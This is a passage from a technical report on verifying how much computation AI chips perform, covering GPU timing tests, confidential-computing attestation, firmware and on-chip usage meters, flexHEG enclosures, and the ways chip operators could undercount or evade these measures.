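The researchers tried the first two tests on a T4, a small GPU designed for inference. Both took longer when a language model was running at the same time. In the proof-of-work test, a model that used about 9 gigabytes of memory caused a longer delay than one that used about 2. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle on an H100. The delay function responds mostly to work on the GPU's ordinary processors, and the matrix puzzle responds mostly to work on its tensor cores, so a verifier could use both to cover more of the chip.

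The memory test gave the clearest result. In a test of an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block of data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory than when it was in the GPU's. That gap is longer than most network delays, so a verifier could observe it remotely. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to share the GPU's memory with the block, so it pushed part of the block out and made the answers late.

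The three computing tests ran continuously, which increased power use and slowed the GPU's legitimate work. The memory test ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes and had little effect on power or speed. But it occupied 60 gigabytes of memory the whole time, three-quarters of the total on a standard 80-gigabyte H100. An operator of large language models would be unlikely to accept that on every chip.

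None of the tests counts operations or identifies the work that caused a delay. A chip serving customers and a chip secretly training a model would both answer late, so the tests are most useful for chips the operator says are idle. If the operator says a chip is broken, the lack of an answer doesn't show whether it is in use. The researchers did not set thresholds for a late answer or measure how often the tests would give false alarms or miss a busy chip.

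### Paused and substituted chips

The operator's software receives each puzzle before the GPU does, so it could pause the hidden work until the GPU had answered. A verifier that sent a puzzle every few minutes would then see normal response times from a chip that was doing hidden work almost continuously. Sending puzzles without a break would prevent this, but would leave the chip less capacity for legitimate work.

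Pausing helps the operator less against the memory test because the operator would have to move the 60-gigabyte block back before answering. But hidden work that fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes could stay there without displacing the block. Smaller models passed the test this way in the experiment.

A more serious weakness is that a different chip can do the task. The researchers propose identifying the GPU model from tiny rounding errors in its arithmetic, which differ between models. Two H100s make the same errors, so an idle H100 could do the task in place of a busy one. The researchers explicitly accept this substitution. It may be harmless if the verifier only wants to know that the operator has a certain kind of chip, but it prevents the test from showing whether a particular chip is busy.

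The number of spare chips the operator needs to hide work depends on how the verifier arranges the tests. If the verifier sent computing puzzles to one chip at a time, a single spare could answer them for a whole data centre. If it put a different 60-gigabyte block of data on every chip, each 80-gigabyte spare could hold only one block. Hiding work on 1,000 chips would then require 1,000 idle ones, which would be very expensive. The operator would not need spares to hide work on chips missing from the verifier's register, because the verifier would never test those chips.

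Timing tests do not fit neatly into the six layers because they run on the AI chip but use none of its security features. Kimpson and colleagues object that the operator's own untrusted hardware does the work. A trusted power meter could strengthen these tests. If a server's meter showed no rise in power while one of its idle chips was supposedly solving a series of matrix puzzles, the verifier would know the answers had come from elsewhere. Neither study tested this combination.

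## Does confidential computing make existing counters trustworthy?

Confidential computing does not make the usage counters in today's GPUs trustworthy. It lets an NVIDIA GPU prove which firmware it is running, but the signed proof does not record how much the chip has been used, and the GPU turns its performance counters off in confidential mode. A firmware update could probably make the GPU sign its own readings, so that the operator's software could no longer alter them. The operator could still attack the chip physically, or run chips without the update.

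Confidential computing runs work in a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's host cannot read or alter. Cloud customers use it to keep their data and models secret from the company whose computers they rent. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the real machine's CPU encrypts. NVIDIA extended this protection to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation and kept it in Blackwell. Attestation gives the customer the evidence they need that a GPU is genuine and correctly set up before they send it any secrets.

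### How a GPU proves what it is running

NVIDIA publishes only part of the design. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how attestation operates on the H100 from NVIDIA's patents, presentations and driver source code, and from their own experiments. The process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A chain of five certificates connects the GPU to NVIDIA's own root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case a dishonest driver supplies a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
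2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and computes a hash of each important component and setting. These hashes are called measurements. The GPU uses some of them to create a second key pair for signing reports, and its permanent key vouches for the new one.
3. The verifier sends a nonce.
4. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data identifying the versions of the driver and firmware.
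5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and compares them with the measurements.

If every check succeeds, the customer can allow the GPU to start work. A comparison can fail without tampering. Some Hopper GPUs repair themselves by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns that these GPUs may fail attestation with older drivers that do not recognise the repair. A verifier that treated every failure as tampering would sometimes accuse an honest operator.

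### What the signature covers

The signed report describes the GPU's state only at the time the verifier requests it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the conclusions that NVIDIA's verification software draws from the report, including the GPU's model and unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce and measurements match, and whether debugging is enabled. It lists no total of operations, hours or joules. If a verifier received valid reports from the same chip on day 1 and day 29 of a training run, it would know that the chip had approved firmware on both days, but not whether the chip had done any work in between.

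NVIDIA does not publicly explain every measurement record, so the list alone does not rule out usage data in the raw report. But a usage total would not work as an ordinary measurement, because the verifier compares each measurement with values NVIDIA published in advance, and NVIDIA cannot predict how much work a customer's chip will do.

The term "driver measurement" can also be misleading, because NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs on the CPU with full access to the machine. A developer on NVIDIA's forum loaded a modified kernel driver and found that attestation still passed. A reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

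This gap matters for metering because usage readings pass through the kernel driver. Closing it requires the CPU to separately attest to all the software in the virtual machine.

### Why confidential mode turns the counters off

NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that someone could otherwise use them to infer what the GPU is doing and attack a customer's secrets indirectly. The concern is realistic, since WAVE used readings of this kind to check the size of a language model.

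Confidential mode also restricts other ways of reaching the GPU. Servers usually have a small management processor with its own network connection, which technicians use to check hardware remotely. In confidential mode, this processor can read only anonymous information about the GPU's health. The GPU also disables an electrical interface that engineers use for debugging.

NVIDIA states that confidential mode disables all performance counters, but does not say how this affects each NVML and DCGM reading. Tensor activity comes from performance counters, so it is probably unavailable. Without it, a verifier can't use the formula C = A × f × K × t. Readings such as power and temperature may still be available, but they give a much less precise estimate of the number of operations.

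NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps the encryption on and restores access to the counters. However, a GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). A verifier could write its own rule to accept the mode, but the customer would lose some protection and the GPU still would not sign the readings.

Outside confidential mode, a GPU can support attestation and still have working counters, as Blackwell GPUs do when Fleet Intelligence monitors them, but the usage readings are still unsigned.

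### Protecting a tenant and protecting a count

Confidential computing and metering guard against different people. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's system mainly aims to stop the host from reading or altering a customer's code and data. Metering has to protect an outside verifier, and the customer may be the one who wants to cheat.

Many large AI developers own at least some of their chips. Such a company controls both the host and the virtual machine, so a barrier between the two does not stop it from altering the count from inside the virtual machine, where it normally has full administrator rights.

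The designers also left two kinds of attack out of their threat model that matter greatly for metering. The first is denial of service, such as cutting off a GPU's network connection or power. This inconveniences a tenant without exposing its data, but it can also be used to withhold a meter's count. The second is sophisticated physical attack. For example, the H100 does not encrypt the main memory inside its package, because NVIDIA considers it highly impractical for an attacker to open the package and read the signals. That assumption is reasonable for a dishonest technician in a shared data centre, but less reasonable for an owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory, work on it for months, and buy another if it breaks.

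An administrator can also switch the protection off by changing the GPU's confidential-mode setting, which is stored in a memory chip, and restarting the GPU. A tenant who requires attestation will notice and refuse to send data, but a regulator has no data to withhold. The GPU will still run the owner's work, and the regulator will receive no valid report. To make attestation useful for metering, the regulator would need a register of chips and some penalty for failing to report.

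Confidential computing also works on a much smaller scale than frontier training. According to NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025, a confidential virtual machine could have one GPU, or eight in a special mode for certain Hopper servers. The example cluster of 100,000 chips would need 12,500 of the larger virtual machines. The confidential modes did not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network equipment read and write a GPU's memory directly. Large clusters often use it to move data between machines, so training across thousands of confidential GPUs would probably have been much slower.

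Ansari (2026) states in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that current confidential computing does not support work on several GPUs. The eight-GPU Hopper mode contradicts this, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a similar mode for Blackwell with encrypted connections between the GPUs. But Ansari still seems right to conclude, more generally, that the technology suits small verification tasks better than whole frontier training runs.

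### Counting inside attested software

A verifier could use trusted software in place of the disabled counters. The operator would run its work inside a program that contains a meter, and attestation would show that the program was the approved version. Researchers built two such systems in 2019, although both measured work on CPUs. Both systems used Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolate part of a program in a protected area called an enclave.

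Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019) designed *AccTEE* for cases where the person supplying a program and the person running it do not trust each other's usage figures. AccTEE counts the program's instructions, weighting slower ones more heavily, and records the program's memory use. It works on programs in WebAssembly, a portable format that many programming languages can be translated into. Before a program runs, AccTEE inserts instructions that increase a counter as each block of code executes. The user's code has no valid way to address that counter, and the enclave keeps the computer's owner from changing it. In tests, the counting slowed programs by at most 10%.

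*S-FaaS*, by Alder, Asokan and colleagues (2019), measures time instead of instructions. It is for cloud services that charge customers for running short functions, where an error of a fraction of a second can affect the bill. A separate thread inside the enclave times the customer's function and detects when the host interrupts it, so the customer doesn't pay for the pause. The function runs inside an interpreter that gives it no access to the timer. The measurements added less than 6.3% to the running time in standard tests.

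A similar system for GPUs would need the CPU to attest the virtual machine's software, including the driver and the meter, and the GPU to attest its own firmware. Intel offers a service that combines the two results in one signed statement. The approved software would also have to prevent the operator from getting administrator access inside the virtual machine. Otherwise the operator could pass attestation with the correct meter and then replace it.

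The meter would record each task the software sent to the GPU. For standard tasks, it could calculate the number of operations from the dimensions of the data. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or about 1.1 trillion. The meter would also have access to the number format.

However, AI companies often write their own GPU programs, and the meter could not tell from the outside how much arithmetic a custom program does. The verifier could allow only approved programs, but that would seriously restrict research. The meter could instead insert counting instructions into each program, as AccTEE does with WebAssembly. On NVIDIA's GPUs, it could insert them into PTX, an intermediate format in which the GPUs can accept programs.

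Two problems would make this harder on a GPU. Thousands of threads run at once, and if they all shared a single counter, they would spend much of their time waiting to update it. The meter could avoid this by keeping many separate counters and adding them up later. GPU programs can also write to memory more freely than WebAssembly programs can, so the operator's code might overwrite the counters. To prevent this, the meter would have to inspect each program before running it. Gu and colleagues mention Honeycomb, a research system that analyses GPU programs in this way for a different purpose. AccTEE's 10% overhead is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of counting on a GPU.

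The S-FaaS approach would be simpler, but it would measure chip-hours instead of operations. Timing tasks was also harder in the confidential modes of NVIDIA's August 2025 release, which did not support CUDA's standard function for measuring the time between two events on the GPU. A meter could use the CPU's clock instead, but the readings might include time that tasks spent waiting to start.

Counting in software has a privacy advantage, because the verifier would receive only the total, not the model or the data. But the total would cover only work that the operator chose to run inside the metered environment. The operator could restart the same GPU in ordinary mode and do work that the software meter would not record.

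### What a firmware update could add

The GPU's own firmware is a better place to meter all of the chip's work, because it runs whether or not the operator uses confidential computing. O'Gara and colleagues describe a form of compute accounting in which a chip collects readings, such as clock cycles, in a secure environment and signs them with its own key. They also note that some hardware-enabled mechanisms may need only changes to firmware or drivers, not new chips.

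On an NVIDIA GPU, updated firmware could read the performance counters at regular intervals and add the results to a running total. When the verifier sent a nonce, the GPU would sign a message containing the nonce, its identity and the total. The verifier would then use ordinary attestation to check that the GPU was running this firmware. The signature, nonce and identity would expose any reading that the driver had altered, replayed or taken from another chip.

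Some of the necessary parts already exist. GPUs can create signed reports, and the report format may be able to hold a plain number such as a usage total. For example, NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, a network card with a similar kind of attestation, reports its firmware version as a plain number instead of a hash, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

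The H100 also protects one kind of report about its own activity. Gu and colleagues found that when a program tries to use memory incorrectly in confidential mode, the GPU's control processor encrypts the details before sending them to the driver. This encryption would not be enough for metering because the driver also has the key, so a modified driver could forge a report. A usage reading needs a signature made with a private key that never leaves the GPU.

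The firmware would have to take control of the counters it relied on. If the operator's software could still reset them or assign them to other events, the GPU would sign a false number. Reserving counters for the meter might interfere with profilers, since some GPUs can read only certain combinations of counters at the same time.

NVIDIA would also need to decide how to meter confidential workloads without exposing them. Detailed readings taken many times a second could reveal a lot about a model. The firmware could keep those readings inside the GPU and release only an hourly total. That would give about 720 numbers per chip each month, which is enough for accounting but far less useful to someone trying to reconstruct a model.

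If the firmware kept its total in ordinary memory, the operator could also hide work by restarting the GPU just before each hourly reading, which would erase almost all of that hour's count. Saving the total in a memory chip on the circuit board would help only if the operator could not replace the contents with an older copy. NVIDIA's public documents do not show whether existing GPUs have suitable protected storage. If they don't, the verifier would need a report at every restart and a rule for how much work to count for any time the reports do not cover.

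### What would still depend on trust

Signed readings would leave the verifier dependent on NVIDIA. The company certifies each GPU's key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that revokes certificates. Someone who stole NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could sign firmware that undercounted, though attestation would reveal it unless they could also forge the reference values. NVIDIA could sign such firmware and publish matching reference values, perhaps under pressure from a government. A foreign treaty partner might be less willing than an American regulator to accept that risk.

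Outsiders would also struggle to check the design. NVIDIA's patents identify one of the GPU's security processors as the source of attestation reports, while a company presentation identifies another. Gu and colleagues could not determine which was correct, but they considered the difference harmless for a tenant, who trusts both processors. A verifier that did not already trust NVIDIA would want to conduct its own inspection of the firmware and hardware.

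Genuinely signed firmware can still contain mistakes. Gu and colleagues found that one security processor on the H100 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so some of its status signals reach the driver unprotected and the host might alter them. This weakness, which they reported to NVIDIA, does not break attestation, but the operator of a metered GPU would have a strong incentive to look for a flaw that did. Once NVIDIA fixed such a flaw, the verifier could reject reports from the old firmware, but it might never learn how much work the operator had already hidden.

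Physical attacks would also remain possible. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the attestation of Intel and AMD processors, and both companies replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. A meter in attested software would be directly exposed because it relies on the CPU's attestation. Readings signed by the GPU would not depend on the CPU's keys, but an owner could try to extract the GPU's own key. With that key, the owner could sign any total in that chip's name until the theft was discovered.

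Researchers who favour firmware mostly do so because it is quick. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie describes an earlier proposal, to build an off-switch from a chip's existing security hardware, as the fastest route to a hardware-backed control. Petrie also warns that a skilled attacker could physically defeat it by concentrating on a single point of failure. Although that proposal was for an off-switch, a firmware meter would have the same strengths and weaknesses, because it would use parts already on the chip and all its readings would depend on one signing key and a small amount of firmware.

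Ansari compares adapted performance counters with two designs that add new metering circuits. He judges the counters the cheapest option but the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware interfaces. If the firmware held a signed total, the operator's software could read it but not change it. That would partly answer Ansari's objection but would do little against physical attack. He recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud providers, and stronger enclosed hardware for international agreements.

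The two views are compatible, since one is about speed and the other about security. A firmware meter would suit a cloud provider that has a reputation to protect and that inspectors can visit. Unlike new circuits, it could also be added to chips that customers have already bought. But the owner would have to install the update, and a smuggler could leave a chip on its old firmware indefinitely.

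## How would a dedicated on-chip meter work?

A dedicated meter would count a chip's arithmetic with circuits made for that purpose, keep the total in storage that only lets it increase, and sign it with a key that never leaves the chip. Unlike existing performance counters, its counters would have fixed wiring and no reset command. Researchers have published several designs, but none is known to have led to a working AI chip.

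### The parts of a meter

O'Gara and colleagues would allow a secure meter to be reset only in permitted circumstances, such as when a licence is renewed. The meter must also pass its readings safely to other parts of the chip, such as the part that signs them. O'Gara and colleagues leave the detailed design open, but the main components follow from these requirements.

Counting would start at event taps, small circuits attached to the arithmetic units. Each time a unit finished an instruction, its tap would report how many operations the instruction had performed. The tap would have to account for the number format, because in one clock cycle the tensor cores in one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors can do about 2,048 operations with 16-bit numbers or 4,096 with 8-bit integers. The chip's ordinary processors would need taps as well, or an operator could do uncounted arithmetic on them. That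 would be slow on an A100, whose ordinary processors have a sixteenth of the tensor cores' peak speed, but an operator with many spare chips might accept the slower speed.

An accumulator would add up the signals from the taps. Each multiprocessor could keep a small local count, which the accumulator would collect many times a second, so signals would not have to cross the chip on every cycle.

The accumulator would lose its total when the power went off, so the meter would also need a monotonic counter in protected memory. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out with use, so it could not record every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total to flash at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails.

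Without a capacitor, the chip could add to its total, each time it started, the most operations it could perform between two saves. With a peak of 10^15 operations a second and hourly saves, that is 3.6 × 10^18 operations. An operator could then not lower the count by cutting the power just before each save. For an honest operator, two restarts during the 29-day example run would add only about 0.7% to a chip's count.

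The last components are the chip's private key and a signing engine. O'Gara and colleagues prefer chips that generate their own keys, because a manufacturer that generated a key elsewhere and copied it onto the chip might fail to delete the original. They suggest that a small, separate cryptographic module could do the signing. Such a module does little except encrypt, sign and check signatures, so it has fewer places where flaws could go unnoticed than a protected environment that can run any program. The module would need to receive the total over a connection that no other part of the chip could write to.

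### Choosing what to count

O'Gara and colleagues list arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor-core use, memory traffic and traffic leaving the chip as useful to meter. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for several of these and for power, according to a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues that Ansari summarises. The table combines the two lists and adds clock cycles.

| Quantity | What a total shows | What it misses |
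|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | How much calculation the chip did | Which model the work was for, and whether the law counts it |
| Instructions | How many commands the chip carried out | The size of each one: some do thousands of operations and some do none |
| Tensor-core use | How long the matrix circuits were busy | The number format, and arithmetic elsewhere on the chip |
| Memory traffic | Bytes moved to and from the chip's memory | Arithmetic that reuses data already on the chip |
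| NVLink traffic | Data exchanged with neighbouring GPUs | Work that fits on one chip, and training that exchanges data rarely |
| PCIe traffic | Data exchanged with the host computer | Work on data already in the GPU's memory |
| Energy | Joules used | The number of operations per joule, which varied 24.8-fold in tests on an A100 |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip was on, and at what speed | Whether it did any work in each cycle |

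Traffic between chips is becoming a weaker sign of training. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Operations match the legal thresholds best, but clock cycles are easier to count. A cycle counter needs only one tap, on the clock signal, and does not have to recognise number formats. Its count also sets an upper limit on how much arithmetic the chip has done, because each chip has a maximum number of operations per cycle. An operator cannot get round this limit by slowing the clock, because the chip would then do less work too.

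The drawback is that the limit can be far above the number of operations the chip actually performed. In the example run, a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second completes 4.5 × 10^15 cycles in 29 days and performs 10^21 operations. At its peak 16-bit rate, it could have performed 2.5 × 10^21 in those cycles. If the verifier also had to allow for 8-bit arithmetic, the limit would be 5 × 10^21, five times the true figure.

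An operation count is more precise than a cycle count, but it misses any operations the taps don't cover. For example, taps that covered only the ordinary multiplication circuits might record little of a model built mostly from the simpler binary multiplications that the BitNet design uses instead. A cycle counter would still include all the time the chip spent on that model. A meter could easily report both totals, and the verifier could investigate chips with many cycles but few operations.

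The verifier may also want to give number formats different weights. Suppose a chip does 6 × 10^20 operations with 16-bit numbers and 4 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which count all formats equally, the total is 10^21. A rule that counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one would give 8 × 10^20. If the meter kept a separate total for each format, the verifier could apply either rule, and the chip would not need replacing if lawmakers changed the weights.

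### The size of the counter

Computers commonly store whole numbers in 64 bits, but an operation counter of that size would soon overflow. A counter with 64 bits has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and returns to zero after the last one. At 10^15 operations a second:

2^64 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 18,400 seconds, or about 5.1 hours

Suppose a verifier read such a counter once a day on a chip working at 40% of that speed. The chip would do 3.5 × 10^19 operations between readings, but the counter would pass its limit once and show an increase of only 1.6 × 10^19. The verifier could not tell from the reading how many times the counter had passed its limit.

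Adding 16 bits would solve the problem for the life of the chip:

2^80 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 1.2 × 10^9 seconds, or about 38 years

A chip ten times as fast would fill an 80-bit counter in just under four years, so a careful designer might choose 96 bits. The designer could also keep a 64-bit counter and have it count in blocks of about a million operations, so that it would last roughly 600 years at the original speed. A 64-bit counter of clock cycles would last more than 300 years without counting in blocks.

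### From two reports to a cluster total

To measure the example run, a verifier could ask each chip for a signed report at the start and another at the end. One chip's reports might contain the following:

| Field | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A417 | A417 |
| Firmware fingerprint | Approved version | Approved version |
| Verifier's nonce | 7c19e2 | e50b84 |
| Report number | 145 | 174 |
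| Restarts since manufacture | 3 | 5 |
| Lifetime clock cycles | 2.25 × 10^16 | 2.70 × 10^16 |
| Lifetime operations | 5.000 × 10^21 | 6.000 × 10^21 |

The verifier would first look up chip A417's public key in the registry and check both signatures. It would then confirm that each report contained the nonce it had sent that day. A real nonce would be much longer than the ones in the table, so that the operator could not guess it and collect a signed report in advance.

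The verifier then checks that the report number and the lifetime totals have not fallen, even though the chip restarted twice. It can also compare the two totals with each other and with the time elapsed. The chip completed 4.5 × 10^15 cycles, which is what a clock running at 1.8 billion cycles a second would produce in 29 days. The operation total rose by 10^21, which is 40% of the 16-bit maximum for that many cycles. An increase above the maximum for the fastest format would mean that the meter was faulty or that someone had tampered with it.

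If the reports pass, the chip's work during the run is the difference between the two lifetime totals:

6.000 × 10^21 − 5.000 × 10^21 = 1.000 × 10^21 operations

The meter never has to be reset, because the verifier can measure any period by subtracting the earlier reading from the later one. The chips do not have to be read at the same time either. If a chip delivered its second report an hour late, the extra work would add only about 0.14% to its count.

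The verifier would repeat this for every chip in the registry, counting each identity once. If 98,000 of the 100,000 chips reported and each had done the same amount of work, their total would be 9.8 × 10^25 operations. The other 2,000 chips could together have done up to 5 × 10^24 operations at their 16-bit peak, so the cluster's total would be between 9.8 × 10^25 and 1.03 × 10^26, a range that includes California's threshold of 10^26.

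### Where to put the meter

Ansari describes three architectures for on-chip metering. The cheapest adapts existing performance counters and has the weaknesses already described. The other two require new circuits, either spread across the chip or grouped in a separate processor.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes the distributed architecture. Each security block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, so the blocks would measure use as part of enforcing a licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

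Because there are thousands of blocks, an attacker cannot defeat the system by breaking one. But the blocks are spread across the whole chip, with no single barrier around them. Ansari also suspects that 40,000 transistors per block are too few. Designers of smartcards and payment terminals have to add circuitry to hide secrets from attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. If such protections made each block four times as large, the blocks would still use only 2% of the chip's transistors, so chip area alone does not seem to rule out the design.

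The third architecture puts the security functions in one processor inside a protected enclosure. Engineers can concentrate their defences on a single boundary, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through such a processor.

### A separate processor beside the chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the enclosed architecture, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a secure processor. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block them. Its software could change as rules changed, but only if a set number of authorised parties, such as governments, signed the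 update.

The accuracy of the processor's count would depend on its access to the chip. Ideally, it would have the chip's instructions, input and output, copies of its memory, and its usage readings. Petrie and colleagues warn that if the chip's design is secret or too complicated to check, an outsider may not be able to trust the chip's readings. The processor could still rely on the traffic it handled and on its own clock, though the clock alone would let it measure only time, not operations.

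A meter could use instructions to count operations without relying on the chip's own counters. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo on the same idea, suggests analysing a program's compute graph, a description of the calculations it will perform, to find the maximum number of operations. The memo also lists performance counters as an input, so the processor could compare this maximum with the measured number. Petrie and colleagues propose that the processor might repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations as a further check.

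Chips in a cluster would also have to exchange data without the operator altering it on the way. Petrie and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast connections, about 900 gigabytes a second, would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. Dedicated encryption circuits could do this work instead.

### Counting shared work once

A simple meter gives a total for each chip, but legal thresholds apply to each model. The flexHEG design would connect the two with signed receipts. When a chip produced an intermediate result, its secure processor would attach a receipt stating how many operations were used to produce that result. Later receipts would build on earlier ones, going back to the random numbers training started from. The receipt for the finished model would show how much computing went into it.

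If each receipt held only a single total, it would overcount, because chips training together combine their results repeatedly. Suppose two chips each do one unit of work per step, then combine their results and add their totals. After one step the total would correctly be 2. From then on, each chip's total would already include the other's earlier work, so adding the totals would count that work twice. The total would be 6 instead of 4 after two steps, and 2,046 instead of 20 after ten.

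To avoid double counting, the receipt could list each chip's contribution separately. When combining two receipts, the processor would keep the larger figure for each chip instead of adding them. After ten steps, the receipt would show 10 units for one chip and 10 for the other. But with 100,000 chips and an 80-bit count for each, the list would take a megabyte, which is a lot to attach to every intermediate result. Petrie and colleagues listed how to combine such histories efficiently without double counting as an open question. According to Ansari, a version of the flexHEG design prevents double counting, but it remains untested.

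Receipts would fit some of the law's distinctions better than a plain meter. The European Commission excludes failed experiments, and a count based on receipts would leave out their operations because nothing in the finished model descended from them. The count would still include recomputed activations unless the processor could recognise them.

An operator might still hide some computing by presenting model-generated text as ordinary training data. The receipts would then omit the computing used to generate that text, which the Commission counts when the data are private. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring developers to keep verifiable records of their training data for later inspection.

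### Protection against physical attack

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware takes more resources to attack than some attackers have. Tamper-evident hardware only leaves marks for an inspector to find. Tamper-responsive hardware detects an attack as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing its keys.

Tamper resistance is probably enough against a minimally adversarial operator. Ansari expects commercial operators to attack mostly through software and firmware, and signed firmware and similar measures can already make such attacks difficult.

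Like CNAS, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient against covert cheating, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. If the operator had opened the enclosures of 3,200 of the example cluster's chips, enough to reach the EU threshold in 90 days, an inspector who examined 100 of the cluster's chips at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one opened enclosure, assuming that opening one always left detectable damage.

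Even a government laboratory that could defeat a single enclosure would struggle to defeat thousands. Ansari argues that the more serious threat from a state is a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

The hardware would have to respond by itself to an openly adversarial operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which breaching the enclosure erases the key that signs reports and can also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Erasing the key would stop the operator from forging reports but not from using the chip. Disabling the chip would prevent both. Neither measure would help if the operator left the enclosure intact and refused to deliver reports.

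Tamper-responsive enclosures already protect some small processors that handle encryption keys. Petrie and colleagues note that IBM and Private Machines sell devices certified to the highest level of the US government's standard for such hardware. A typical enclosure contains a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change when it is cut, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off. O'Gara and colleagues describe another approach, which doesn't need a battery. The chip derives its key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, and opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer recreate the key.

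AI chips produce far more heat than these processors. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a large chip losing 700 watts of heat through 2 centimetres of copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. That would be tolerable if the outside stayed at 20°C, but they say specific designs need proper thermal analysis.

A false alarm could destroy a working chip. If each enclosure had a 1% chance per year of triggering by mistake, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. The cluster would also have about 48 ordinary hardware failures a day, but many of those need only a restart. Operators would probably accept the system only if the false-alarm rate were well below 1% a year.

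Putting several GPUs in one enclosure would reduce the number of enclosures, but Petrie and colleagues point out that GPUs often fail, and repairing one would mean opening an enclosure that contained others. An attacker would also gain several chips from a single break-in.

### Privacy and trust in the designer

Like existing counters, a detailed meter could reveal a company's secrets. Totals for each number format, for example, would give clues to how the company trained its models. Petrie and colleagues propose that the secure processor report only the minimum the rule requires. It could sign a statement that a particular model took fewer than 10^25 operations, without reporting every chip's work. The processor would send nothing without the owner's permission, and the owner could review each message.

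Operators might still suspect that the meter contains a backdoor. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls, with a built-in way for government agencies to listen. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues recommend publishing the design of any meter so that companies can check what it does, although chip designers may worry about revealing too much of the surrounding chip.

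The verifier has to trust the designer too, because a hidden flaw could let a favoured operator undercount. Petrie and colleagues suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also describe using three secure processors from different manufacturers and accepting a result only when two produce it. A separate secure processor makes such checks easier than one built into a proprietary GPU. But someone could divert GPUs from the supply chain before the processor was added, so each GPU would have to be designed not to work without it.

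Event taps inside the GPU are harder for outsiders to inspect. Greater chip complexity makes the security circuits harder for attackers to find, but O'Gara and colleagues note that it also makes malicious circuits harder for inspectors to find.

### Cost, existing chips and development time

The extra silicon is likely to be cheap compared with the chip, but design, testing and enclosures would add to the cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. For the example cluster, 2% is the price of 2,000 chips. Nobody has published a production cost for the meter to compare with these figures.

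Chips already sold cannot gain new internal circuits, so Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting them with external components. A modified network card could monitor the data passing between machines, or a device in a spare PCIe slot could read the GPU's memory. Owners might find these parts easier to remove than a meter inside the chip, so a retrofit might also need an enclosure. A sophisticated operator could also send false data to the PCIe device, because the readings would pass through several other components.

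Metered chips would take years to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they expect older chips to remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

Ansari's estimate is similar. He relies on the CNAS report, which allowed 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. A programme that began when he published his study in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034. He warns that governments may be able to require such meters easily only until sometime between 2032 and 2036, because doing so depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips.

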